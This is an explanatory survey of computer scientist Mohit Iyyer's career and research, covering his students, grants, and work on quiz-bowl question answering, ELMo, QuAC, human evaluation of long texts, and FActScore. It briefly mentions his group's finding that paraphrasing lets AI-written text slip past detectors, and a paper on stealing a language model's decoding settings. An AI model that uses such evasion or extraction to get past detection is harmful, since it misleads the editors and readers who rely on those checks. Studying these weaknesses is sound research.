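# Mohit Iyyer: career and research, from Maryland to UMass Amherst and back

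## Education, posts, students and awards

Mohit Iyyer is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, College Park. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that makes computers handle human language. On his 2026 homepage, he lists his current interests as generating long texts, understanding long inputs, AI agents that write with people, and detecting AI-generated text.

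Editors now run submissions through AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words, which lets it write. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), Windsor Johnston reported that a prospective client told Sally McGraw, a nonfiction writer with more than 20 years' experience, that several detectors had flagged her sample. McGraw says she wrote all of it herself. Iyyer's group has measured how often detectors and human readers correctly judge whether a text is AI-written. It has also worked with staff of Pangram, a company that sells a detector, to estimate how much AI-written text American newspapers publish.

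The false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly labels as AI-written, is what matters for someone in McGraw's position. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector labels as human-written. A detector that flags text more readily catches more AI text but also accuses more people. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared four detectors and found that only Pangram's could catch AI text reliably while keeping its false positive rate at or below 0.005 (five in a thousand human-written texts).

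Iyyer started working on detection late. His early work used word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words so that a program can compute with their meaning. Like most of his field, he scored his systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Many benchmarks require a short answer or a label. Much of his later research is about long-form text, from a paragraph to a whole book, where it is much harder to determine the right answer.

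### Education and posts

The fullest source for Iyyer's career is his own CV, which covers the period up to February 2025. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Washington University in St. Louis in 2012, with minors in bioinformatics and creative writing. In the University of Maryland's *Mohit Iyyer Joins Computer Science Faculty as an Associate Professor*, he said he had always wondered "whether, and if so, how, a computer can write an engaging story", and credited his doctoral advisers with letting him pursue this interest.

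Iyyer was a graduate student at Maryland from 2012 to 2017, advised by Jordan Boyd-Graber and Hal Daumé III. He worked mostly in the Computational Linguistics and Information Processing (CLIP) Lab. He interned under Richard Socher at the AI company MetaMind in spring 2015, and under Scott Yih and Ming-Wei Chang at Microsoft Research in Redmond in summer 2016. He published with Socher on a question-answering network that also led to a patent, and with Yih and Chang on answering a series of linked questions.

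Iyyer was a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI from 2017 to 2018, supervised by Luke Zettlemoyer and, again, by Yih. During that year he and six co-authors wrote the paper on ELMo, a method for making word vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence.

UMass Amherst hired him as an assistant professor in 2018 and promoted him to associate professor in 2023. Zsana Hoskins wrote in *Former CLIP Graduate Student Returns as Faculty Member* (2025), a news story from the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies, that he spent four years at UMass, but his CV lists him there from 2018 to 2025. The CV is almost certainly right, because an earlier version of his homepage lists UMass courses in every calendar year from 2018 to 2024. Enrollment in his graduate class in advanced NLP grew from 110 students in spring 2022 to 204 in spring 2024.

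He started at Maryland as an associate professor in January 2025, keeping an adjunct post at UMass. He also has an affiliate appointment in UMIACS. Jenna Russell, one of his doctoral students, dates the lab's move to 11 January. By mid-2026, his University of Maryland profile listed him as faculty director of the Master of Science in Artificial Intelligence.

Returning to Maryland made Iyyer a colleague of his former teachers. Philip Resnik, a linguist who sat on his PhD committee, told Hoskins that Iyyer's combination of depth and breadth was "formidable", though a university news story welcoming him would be unlikely to include criticism. Daumé is still at Maryland. Boyd-Graber has since left for Nanyang Technological University, according to the CLIP Lab's *People* page as of 30 November 2026.

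### Students

Seven people had finished a PhD with Iyyer by April 2026. UMass NLP's *Alumni* page and his CV list the same years and employers for the five who graduated in 2023 and 2024, differing only on which part of Google hired Krishna.

| Student | Years | Research with Iyyer | Post after the PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalpesh Krishna | 2018–2023 | Long answers to questions; paraphrasing as a way past detectors | Research scientist, Google |
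| Tu Vu | 2018–2023 | Reusing what a model learned on one task for another | Research scientist, Google DeepMind, and assistant professor, Virginia Tech |
| Simeng Sun | 2019–2024 | Whether models make use of long inputs | Research scientist, Nvidia |
| Andrew Drozdov (co-adviser Andrew McCallum) | 2018–2024 | Learning sentence structure without hand-labelled examples | Research scientist, Databricks |
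| Nader Akoury | 2018–2024 | Story writing and video-game dialogue | Postdoctoral researcher, Cornell |
| Katherine Thai | 2020–2025 | Literary analysis and translation | Founding research scientist, Pangram |
| Yixiao Song (co-adviser Rajesh Bhatt) | 2022–2025 | Checking facts in long answers | Research scientist, Google |

Six of the seven went to companies, and one of them, Vu, also took a faculty job. That is decent evidence that employers value people from this group. It is weaker evidence about Iyyer's advising, because a list of jobs doesn't show how good the students were when they arrived.

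Thai's case gives some idea of how Iyyer picks students. She told her colleague Bradley Emi (2025), in *Employee Spotlight*, that she had studied mathematics, computer science and English and had never taken an NLP course when she applied. Her undergraduate thesis was called "Narrative Mechanisms of Frustration", and Iyyer at first thought the mechanisms were technical ones from computer science. They were literary, but he found her background compelling anyway. She finished at UMass in December 2025 with a thesis on ways people and AI work together on text (Pangram, *Katherine Thai*).

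Marzena Karpinska, the only postdoctoral researcher listed for the group, is now a senior researcher at Microsoft. Iyyer's CV lists her in the group from 2020 to 2024, but his earlier homepage gives 2021 as her start date. She co-authored much of the group's work in which people judged text, including a 2021 paper on the perils of hiring crowd workers to evaluate machine-written stories, research on literary translation, and a 2025 study of readers who can spot AI writing.

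Five graduate students moved with Iyyer from UMass to Maryland. Hoskins did not name them, but the CLIP Lab's page has exactly five current PhD students from his group, so these are very probably the same people. All five were still working on their doctorates at the end of November 2026:

- Yapei Chang first worked with Iyyer in 2020, as an undergraduate at Smith College, and has written on how to evaluate summaries of whole books.
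- Yekyung Kim tests models on very long inputs. She is also first author of a 2026 paper in which Kim, Chang and colleagues studied how essays by different language models converge on the same arguments.
- Chau Minh Pham builds datasets for training models to follow instructions, with the aim of better reasoning over long inputs and better open-ended writing.
- Rishanth Rajendhran has worked on making automatic fact-checking of long answers faster.
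- Jenna Russell, a former data scientist at Bank of America, spent one semester at UMass before the move and studies how to detect AI text.

A sixth student, Shufan Wang, joined in 2019 and was still listed on Iyyer's homepage in April 2026, but is not on the CLIP Lab's page. Wang's own page, which may be out of date, lists UMass as the affiliation, so Wang probably never transferred to Maryland.

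### Collaborators

Boyd-Graber co-wrote ten of the conference papers on Iyyer's CV, dated 2014 to 2020. Many of them are about quiz bowl, a trivia contest in which players may interrupt a question as soon as they know the answer. Daumé co-wrote six of Iyyer's papers, including the quiz-bowl system and work on fictional characters. Varun Manjunatha has worked with Iyyer over the longest period, with joint papers in 2015 on classifying text, in 2017 on comic books, and in 2026 on whether AI can write professional reports.

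Iyyer also kept working with people from his year at the Allen Institute. He and John Wieting built a system for paraphrasing sentences in 2018, and in 2023, with Krishna, they showed that paraphrasing could get AI text past detectors. Eunsol Choi worked with him on a 2018 dataset of question-and-answer conversations and later on how to judge long answers, including answers to culturally specific questions in 23 languages. Zettlemoyer co-wrote the ELMo paper with him and, in 2023, a paper on a method for checking a long text one small factual claim at a time.

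At UMass, Iyyer worked with McCallum on sentence structure, with Brendan O'Connor on bias in American football commentary, and with Amir Houmansadr on security, including how an outsider can steal the settings a language model uses to choose its words. Kyle Lo and Tanya Goyal, from outside UMass, worked with him on a series of papers about whether models can summarise or understand entire books.

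The tie to Pangram is more recent and is relevant to judging the resulting work. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2026) relies on Pangram's detector for its estimates, and three of its co-authors, Thai, Emi and Max Spero, are from Pangram.

### Awards, grants and conference service

Five of the awards on Iyyer's CV went to a paper or a demonstration, and he shares each of them with co-authors. By convention in NLP the first author did most of the work and the last is usually the senior one, so his place in the list says something about his part. He is first of five authors on the 2016 paper about changing relationships between fictional characters, which won best long paper at NAACL, the North American conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). On the ELMo paper, which won the same prize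 in 2018, he is third of seven. The quiz-bowl demonstration that won a prize at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2015 lists him second of four, after Boyd-Graber. (His CV has this as "Best Demonstration" in one place and "Outstanding Demonstration" in another.)

Iyyer's two awards from 2023 were for papers written while he was an adviser. LongEval, a set of guidelines for having people judge long summaries, won an outstanding paper award at EACL, the European computational linguistics conference. Krishna was the first author and Iyyer the fourth of seven. The paper on stealing the settings that control how a language model picks words won a distinguished paper award at CCS, a computer security conference. Ali Naseh was the first author and Iyyer the third of four.

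Iyyer has received three individual awards: Maryland's Larry S. Davis Doctoral Dissertation Award in 2017, a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2021, and Samsung AI Researcher of the Year in 2022. The CAREER award is a research grant of $532,000 over five years for building assistants that help people write stories.

That grant is one of three large ones for work on fiction. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, gave $822,365 for 2022 to 2024 to improve AI translation of novels into English. The sum is unusual for literary translation, and so was one of the expenses. Thai recalls that the group hired literary translators with doctorates in comparative literature. The NSF gave another $621,352 for a game in which students learn science by writing stories with a machine. Iyyer led that project with Andrew Lan and others. The largest grants outside fiction are $1.2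 million from the NSF for research on sentence structure with McCallum, and UMass's $554,000 share of an NSF grant, led by Choi, for research on answering questions at length in many languages.

Iyyer puts his grant total at almost $5 million over five years. The 17 items on his list add up to $4.99 million, but the earliest dates from 2018, and the sum counts several shared grants in full, including the $1.2 million grant with McCallum and a $250,000 Amazon Alexa project that Hamed Zamani led, so Iyyer personally directed a good deal less. The list is more useful as a guide to what funders thought he was good at, and the three fiction grants make up about two fifths of the total.

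In February 2025 Iyyer reported more than 28,000 citations and an h-index of 44, meaning that 44 of his papers had at least 44 citations each. Every co-author gets full credit for a paper's citations, so ELMo adds as much to his total as to that of its first author, Matthew Peters. People also cite papers for many reasons, including to disagree with them.

ACL (2026) received more than 12,148 submissions for its annual meeting and accepted 2,296 into the main conference, about 19%, and another 2,163 into a secondary volume called Findings. Iyyer's group had two papers in the main conference that year, the newspaper study and one on stories assembled from human-written fragments, and he co-authored at least one more in Findings. Reviewers judge whether a paper looks new and sound but rarely rerun the experiments, so anyone who wants to know whether a result holds has to look at the study itself.

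Iyyer was a senior area chair at ACL every year from 2022 to 2025, overseeing reviews for a whole subfield. In 2024 he was also ethics chair of the language-modelling conference COLM. He helped organise a small workshop on how computers understand narrative every year from 2019 to 2025. Snigdha Chaturvedi, a co-author of the 2016 paper on fictional relationships, ran the last two editions with him.

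## Systems built at Maryland and the Allen Institute

From 2014 to 2018 Iyyer mostly built systems that answered questions or labelled text, and he judged them mainly by their benchmark scores. General-purpose language models have since replaced these systems. The papers are still useful because they show that a system could get some good scores with much less grasp of language than researchers had assumed.

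### Quiz bowl

A quiz bowl question describes a person, event or book in four to six sentences without naming it. The clues go from obscure to nearly obvious, so players who know the subject well can buzz early. Keyword matching does badly on the early clues, which sometimes contain no names.

Iyyer, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2014), in *A Neural Network for Factoid Question Answering over Paragraphs*, introduced QANTA. It is a neural network, a program that adjusts a large set of numbers to fit its training examples, and it can revise its guess after every sentence:

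1. A parser marks how the words in a sentence depend on each other, for example which noun is the subject of the verb.
2. The network combines word vectors from the bottom of this tree upwards. The vector for word $n$ is $h_n = f(W_v x_n + b + \sum_k W_{R(n,k)} h_k)$. Here $x_n$ is the word's own vector, and each $h_k$ is the vector of a word that depends on it. The matrix $W_{R(n,k)}$ differs for each grammatical relation, so a noun has a different effect as a subject than as an object. The network learns the matrices and the constant $b$, and $f$ keeps the values within a fixed range.
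3. The network averages its vectors for all the sentences heard so far.
4. A classifier picks the most probable answer from a fixed list.

Training moved each clue's vector towards the vector of the right answer and away from those of 100 wrong ones. On 699 history questions, the accuracy in per cent was:

| System | After one sentence | After two | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (bag of words) | 27.5 | 51.3 | 53.1 |
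| Search over past questions | 37.5 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| QANTA | 47.1 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Search over past questions and Wikipedia | 53.7 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| QANTA combined with the Wikipedia search | 59.8 | 81.8 | 82.3 |

QANTA beat search on the same data by almost ten points after one sentence and by about two on whole questions, so the network helped most where keywords were scarce. It did worse on literature, with 36.4% accuracy after one sentence and 69.1% on whole questions.

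The team narrowed the game by dropping every answer that came up fewer than six times, which left 451 history answers and 595 literature answers. About two thirds of the original answers had come up only once or twice. Iyyer and colleagues also compared the combined system with 22 skilled players. It tied or beat 16 of them on history but only eight on literature. For this comparison, the system answered at the moments when each person had buzzed, so its timing was not tested.

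In a live match, the 2015 version of QANTA first generated a large pool of guesses and then had to choose when to buzz, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Quiz Bowl robot wins match with Jeopardy champ*. In Chicago it led four top-ranked players going into the last question, but they tied the score at 200–200, according to the University of Maryland Language Science Center's *Question* (2015). A post on the community site MetaFilter, *We have not yet developed chair-tossing technology* (2015), identifies the four as *Jeopardy!* champions. On 2 October QANTA beat Ken Jennings, the record holder for the longest winning streak on that show. UMIACS's *Computerized Question-Answering System Built by UMD, UC Boulder Bests "Jeopardy!" Champion* (2015) gives the score as 300 to 160, though the Colorado article gives Jennings 165.

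One match is weak evidence. Under standard scoring a correct answer earns 10 points, so the margin over Jennings amounts to about 14 questions, and a set that suited him better could have removed much of it. Quiz bowl also rewards fast buzzing, not just knowledge. The two matches didn't test the same system, because Boyd-Graber and Iyyer were adding more of Wikipedia to it between the two matches, as the University of Colorado Boulder (2015) reported that July. The next year QANTA lost "badly" to a strong human team, Boyd-Graber told UMIACS. The accuracy table is therefore better evidence of how good the method was than the win over Jennings.

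Other systems soon surpassed QANTA. One of them, OUSIA, won the computer contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, according to the QANTA project's list of *Past events*. The project now runs contests in which people and AI systems can play as teammates, and its *Competitions* page announces a 2026 edition with questions that combine text and images.

### Averaging the words

Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues tested how much QANTA's use of grammar contributed by leaving it out in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification* (2015). Their deep averaging network averages all the word vectors in a text, passes the average through a few layers, and uses the result to choose a label.

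Averaging word vectors discards word order. Suppose the vector for "dog" is (1, 0), "bites" is (0, 3) and "man" is (2, 0). The average for both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" is (1, 1). Every later layer therefore receives the same input for both sentences, so training cannot make the network distinguish them.

Swapping "loved" for "despised" in a long sentence barely changes the average, but each layer of the network can magnify that small difference. In labeling film-review sentences positive or negative, plain averaging scored 83.6%, the deep version 86.3%, and the best model that used parse trees 86.9%. On a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, the deep version trailed that model by more, 47.7% to 50.6%.

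The model took 136 seconds to make one pass through the five-point training data on a single laptop core, compared with 431 seconds for a deep network that used parse trees. A convolutional network, which looks at short runs of neighbouring words, took 2,452 seconds, but it reached 88.1% on the two-way test.

The quiz bowl results weakened the case for QANTA, the 2014 paper's model. The averaging network answered 71.8% of whole history questions correctly, against QANTA's 73.7%, and took 18 seconds per pass instead of 314. After one sentence, when grammar should matter most, QANTA led by only 0.7 points. Adding Wikipedia sentences to the training data raised the averaging network's score to 77.1% but barely changed QANTA's, possibly because those sentences are structured differently from quiz questions.

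The averaging network mishandled negation, labelling "the movie was not bad" as negative because "not" and "bad" each count towards a negative label. Iyyer and colleagues collected 92 harder sentences containing both a negation and a "but". The averaging network got 53.3% of them right and the tree-based one 51.1%. Of the 48 whose true label was positive, the tree-based network got 20 right (41.7%) and the averaging network 18 (37.5%). A difference of two sentences is far too small to show that syntax helps. I think it is more reasonable to conclude that the benchmark contained few sentences on which either kind of model could show an advantage.

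The transformer, a network design from 2017, later made this trade-off much less necessary because it accounts for word order without a parse tree and trains efficiently on modern chips.

### Fictional relationships and comics

In *Feuding Families and Former Friends*, Iyyer, Guha and colleagues (2016) used averaging again, this time to trace how relationships between characters change over a novel. They collected 380,408 passages, each mentioning exactly two characters, from 1,383 books, with no labels marking the passages as friendly or hostile.

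The model instead learned by compression. It averaged the word vectors in a passage, added vectors for the two characters and the book, and used the result to compute weights over a small set of vectors called "descriptors" (30 in the main test). It then tried to rebuild the passage's average from the weighted descriptors. Training rewarded a mix that resembled the real passage more than passages picked at random, so descriptors came to stand for things that recur across many books. After training, an outside annotator named each descriptor based on the words closest to it. For example, the annotator chose "sadness" for the descriptor near "regretful", "rueful" and "pity".

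A relationship also needs some continuity, since two people in love don't usually stop because one scene fails to mention it. The model therefore mixed each new set of weights with the previous one:

$$d_t = \alpha \cdot \text{new}_t + (1-\alpha)\, d_{t-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, half of each state carries over from the passage before. The sequence of states is the relationship's trajectory.

There was no answer key, so crowd workers judged the output in two tests. In the first, they had to pick out an intruder added to five words from one descriptor. They succeeded 73% of the time with this model, compared with about 50% for three older topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. In the second, seven workers per relationship read a plot summary and chose between this model's trajectory and an older model's. They preferred the new one for 87 of 125 relationships. Agreement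 among the workers was only fair, and they compared the trajectories with summaries and did not have to read the books. The result shows that workers preferred this model to one older model, but it doesn't show that the trajectories were right. The model missed the love between Charles Darnay and Lucie Manette in *A Tale of Two Cities*, apparently because the whole book is so sad.

*Unsupervised Learning of Evolving Relationships Between Literary Characters*, a 2017 follow-up that Iyyer co-wrote, added richer linguistic features to the method. Language models that can process a whole novel have since made such purpose-built models unnecessary for most uses.

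For *The Amazing Mysteries of the Gutter* (2016), presented at a conference in 2017, Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues assembled 1.2 million panels from American comic books published from 1938 to 1954. Comics leave out much of the action between panels, and readers fill it in. The researchers tested a system on tasks with known correct answers. They gave it three panels and asked it to choose the next panel's dialogue or picture from three candidates. In another task, it had to match two lines of dialogue to the right speech balloons.

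| Task | Chance | Best machine | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the dialogue | 33.3% | 61.0% | 84% |
| Choose the picture | 33.3% | 63.2% | 88% |
| Match lines to balloons | 50.0% | 70.9% | 87% |

For the first two tasks, the table gives results for the hard version, in which the wrong candidates came from nearby pages. When they came from random comics, the best model chose the right picture 85.7% of the time. Most of that improvement must have come from matching drawing styles and colours, which has little to do with following a story.

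The human scores came from the researchers, who solved 100 items per task and knew the material better than ordinary readers would. With 100 items, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so sampling error can't explain a gap of more than 20 points on the two choice tasks. Iyyer and colleagues used multiple choice to test whether a system could follow the story, and because comics dialogue is full of dialect and rare words, which makes generated text hard to score. Models trained on text and images together have since replaced the networks they tested.

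### ELMo

All these systems began with one fixed vector per word, so "bank" had the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about money. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), on which Iyyer was third of seven authors, introduced ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models), in which a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in.

ELMo contains two language models, trained on about 30 million sentences. One reads forwards and predicts each next word, and the other reads backwards and predicts each previous word. Both use LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time and keep a memory of what they have read. In "she went to the bank to withdraw money", the forward model has read only "she went to the" when it reaches "bank", and many words could follow that phrase. The backward model has already read "money" and "withdraw". ELMo joins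 the two models' internal vectors, so the vector for "bank" depends on the words on both sides of it.

There are three layers of such vectors for each word: a first one that ignores context and two that use it. ELMo combines them in a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k^{task} = \gamma^{task} \sum_{j=0}^{L} s_j^{task}\, h_{k,j}$$

Here $h_{k,j}$ is the vector for word $k$ at layer $j$, and $L$ is 2. The weights $s_j$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ scales the result. Each task has its own learned weights and scale, while the language models stay fixed.

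The word "bank" is a common example, also used in *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), and made-up numbers can illustrate the sum. In this example, the first number in each vector stands for money and the second for rivers, the layer weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the scale is 1. Layer 0 is (0.5, 0.5) in every sentence. In the sentence about withdrawing money, layers 1 and 2 are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1), so the sum is (0.76, 0.24). In "we sat on the bank of the river", the two numbers within each of those layers are swapped, so the sum is (0.24, 0.76). Real ELMo vectors are far longer, and their individual numbers don't have such clear meanings.

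The first LSTM layer was better for identifying parts of speech, and the second was better for distinguishing the senses of a word. This is a good reason to weight the layers separately for each task.

Peters and colleagues added ELMo to an existing system for each of six tasks:

| Task | Best earlier system | Without ELMo | With ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a paragraph | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
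| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Working out who did what to whom | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| Linking mentions of the same person or thing | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Finding names | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 |
| Rating sentiment on five levels | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 |

The scores use different measures, so only comparisons within a row make sense. All six were records, though the one for judging whether one sentence follows from another beat the previous best by only 0.1 points, less than the variation between training runs. Gains across all six tasks are more convincing than any single record. ELMo also reduced the need for labelled data. On the who-did-what task, a system with ELMo trained on 1% of the examples did about as well as a system without it trained on 10%.

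Google released BERT later in 2018, and it soon displaced ELMo. BERT replaced the LSTMs with a transformer. ELMo processed text with separate forward and backward models and then combined their outputs, whereas every layer of BERT uses the words on both sides together. Users also trained all of BERT further on their own task, instead of feeding fixed vectors into a separate system. Later language models wrote out the answer as text, so one model could do all six tasks from instructions. The approach ELMo helped to establish, training first on a great deal of unlabelled text and then reusing the result, has survived.

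### QuAC

*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), from the same year, introduced a dataset of conversations about Wikipedia articles. Iyyer is one of four authors credited with equal contributions. A "student" sees an article's opening paragraph and the title of one section, and asks questions to learn what the section says. A "teacher" can read the section but may answer only by selecting an excerpt of up to 30 words or word pieces, or by marking the question as unanswerable. The dataset has 98,407 questions in 13,594 conversations. About a fifth of the questions have no answer in the text. In a sample of 100 questions, 86 made sense only in context, such as "What was he like in that episode?"

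The main score, F1, measures the word overlap between a system's answer and a person's. It balances the share of the system's words that appear in the person's answer against the share of the person's words that appear in the system's. People scored 81.1 when their answers were compared with each other's, and the best system scored 60.1. Without the earlier questions and answers, that system scored 50.2.

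The gap is 21 points partly because Choi and colleagues left out roughly the tenth of questions on which people agreed least. With those questions included, people score 74.7 and the best system 57.8, a gap of about 17 points. Choi and colleagues also write that the system matched an average person on 60% of questions, but their results table gives about 55%.

These gaps apply to the systems of 2018. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) included QuAC among its many tests for general-purpose models. The model received the section and at least two earlier exchanges, then wrote the next answer. *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025) still lists QuAC among the field's datasets.

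Word overlap is a tolerable measure when every answer is an excerpt from the same page, but it is unreliable when a system writes its own answers. In one QuAC conversation, the reference answer says that Daffy Duck "first appeared in Porky's Duck Hunt". The answer "he made his debut in a 1937 cartoon" would be correct but score zero, because the only word it shares with the reference is "in", which the scorer ignores. "First appeared in Porky's Hare Hunt" would score about 80, even though it names the wrong cartoon.

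The problem is worse with whole paragraphs. An overlap score doesn't measure whether the fourth sentence contradicts the first, whether the system invented a fact, or whether anyone would want to keep reading. For a story, there may be nothing sensible to compare with, since two good endings to the same story may have no events in common.

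## Studies in which people read, wrote and judged long texts

At UMass, Iyyer's group first measured how poorly overlap scores reflect the quality of long answers. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) used ELI5, a dataset of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They built a system that looked up Wikipedia passages before writing an answer, and it reached the top of the public leaderboard. They then checked whether its high score reflected good answers.

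The leaderboard measured answer quality with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a human-written one. On the validation questions, copying the question five times scored 20.0, more than two published systems (16.1 and 18.5). The new system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 against the other human answers. In 203 comparisons, however, volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time.

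The system also made almost no use of the passages it looked up. Replacing them with random ones lowered its score by only 0.2 points. One likely reason is that reworded versions of at least 81% of a sample of validation questions appeared in the training data.

Most of the volunteers were computer science graduate students, who often didn't know enough about a topic to tell whether an answer was correct. Their preferences are good evidence against using ROUGE-L to judge answers, but they don't show that the human-written answers were true.

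### Paid raters

An obvious alternative is to pay people to rate the text, and many researchers did this through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small sums. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested these raters on 200 short stories by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose stories tended to wander away from the prompt. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Three English teachers rated the same stories. The average ratings were:

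| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance to prompt, human | Relevance to prompt, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers shown one kind of story | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers shown both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from running the same task on three days with different workers. On the worst day, workers rated human stories barely higher than GPT-2's. Most of the 45 papers that Karpinska and colleagues surveyed did not report enough about their raters for a reader to judge whether their results had the same problem.

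Many workers weren't reading the stories. According to Amazon's records, one worker spent an average of six minutes per story, but that worker's submissions were an average of only 22 seconds apart. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on human-written stories and 87 on GPT-2's, which took longer partly because the teachers kept trying to work out what the author had meant. Discarding workers who typically spent under 40 seconds per story removed about 42% of the ratings.

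The first three teachers were a small sample from the researchers' own circle. They rated all the human-written stories a week before the machine-generated ones, so the order could have affected their scores. Three other teachers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, gave similar results. Even teachers agreed no better than chance on how enjoyable a story was. They were still worth the extra money, since rating 200 stories cost $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $144 on Mechanical Turk.

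### Writers who edit the machine

The group had already tried a different way to measure usefulness, by how much of a machine's suggestion a writer keeps. Storium is an online game in which players write a story together, taking turns as characters or narrator. In *STORIUM*, Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2 on 5,743 of its stories and added a button that let players ask for the next few sentences. Players could then cut, change or add to the suggestion before publishing.

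The score is the share of the model's suggestion that the writer keeps. If the model offers 40 words and the writer keeps a six-word phrase, the score is 15%. Matches made up only of words like "the" and "of" don't count. Over three months, Akoury and colleagues collected about 175 edited suggestions for each of two versions of the model, which differed in how they picked the next word. Writers kept 15.6% of the text from one version and 9.9% from the other.

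Writers also rated the suggestions. For the better version, the share they kept rose with relevance to the story (a correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect) but was barely related to fluency (0.13), which makes sense because almost everything GPT-2 wrote was fluent. Nine of the ten players interviewed named relevance as the main thing to improve.

I would trust these judgements more than those of Mechanical Turk workers, because the players cared about the stories. But the measure misses suggestions that give a writer an idea when the writer keeps none of the words. It is also slow, and players on one hobby site may want different things from a novelist or a journalist. The percentages are out of date, because GPT-2 could take in only about 1,000 words and word pieces at once, while the average story in the dataset had more than 19,000.

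### Judging one small piece at a time

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% had no human evaluation of those summaries. It recommended splitting a summary into clauses, asking whether the source supports each one, and averaging the answers. Scoring a whole summary out of 100 invites disagreement, because one reader may take off five points for a wrong name and another may take off 30.

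To test the method, Krishna and colleagues had three freelancers judge every clause of 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories and some of biomedical papers. On the fiction, the typical spread between judges (the standard deviation) was 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 18.5 when judges marked whole summaries. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the whole-summary marks came from an earlier project with different judges. For the biomedical papers, they collected both kinds of judgement themselves, and the spread fell from 11.8 with whole-summary marking to 7.3 with clause-by-clause marking. When they stopped the summarisers from copying long phrases, the spread fell only from 11.7 to 9.3.

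LongEval has two other guidelines:

- Judges can save time by checking a random half of the clauses. This ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as checking everything, but increased the spread between judges by 30–40%.
- Judges should read the whole source and not rely on automatic highlighting of relevant sentences. They spotted planted errors with 93% accuracy without highlights and 92% with them.

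Closer agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are right, and the method measures only whether a summary is faithful to its source. A summary can have every clause judged faithful and still be badly organised or leave out the ending.

### FActScore and the missing fact

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied the same idea to texts with no single source document. They split a text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked every fact against a trusted source such as Wikipedia. For a text $y$ with a set of facts $A_y$ and a source $C$, the score is

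$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A biography with 20 facts, 13 of which Wikipedia supports, scores 65%. A model's score is the average over all its texts, not counting the times it declines to answer.

Freelancers checked biographies of 183 people written by three systems. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems made more errors later in a biography than at the start. The systems date from 2023, so these figures don't show what chatbots get wrong today.

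Human checking cost $4 per biography, too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. They reported that it came within two percentage points of the human score, but that result uses the best variant for each system. The variant that came within 1.4 points on InstructGPT and ChatGPT was 9.9 points off on PerplexityAI. A variant can also get the average right because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. This is fine for ranking models but much less useful for telling a reader which sentences to distrust.

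A more basic problem is that the score doesn't account for what a text leaves out. Min and colleagues gave the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that mentions that her father's annulment removed her from the succession, but not how she regained her place and became queen. Every statement in such a text can be correct. A model can also improve its score by saying less. In the example with 20 facts, deleting five of the seven unsupported ones raises the score from 65% to 13/15, or 87%.

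Researchers still use the measure. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version, and *FactCorrector* (2026) combines the share of supported facts with a simple recall score based on whether the text contains a target number of supported facts. This penalises very short answers, but even trivial facts count towards the target if they are supported.

In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) retrieve documents about a question and extract a list of facts that a good answer might include. They ask a language model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and for salience (how central it is to the topic), then rescale both ratings to between 0 and 1 and add them to get the fact's weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the listed facts.

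Suppose the list for Mary I has four facts. Her return to the succession is rated 5 on both ratings, which gives it a weight of 2. The other three facts are minor and are rated 2 on both, which gives them a weight of 0.5 each. An answer with only the minor facts covers 75% of the list, but its weighted recall is 1.5/3.5, or 43%.

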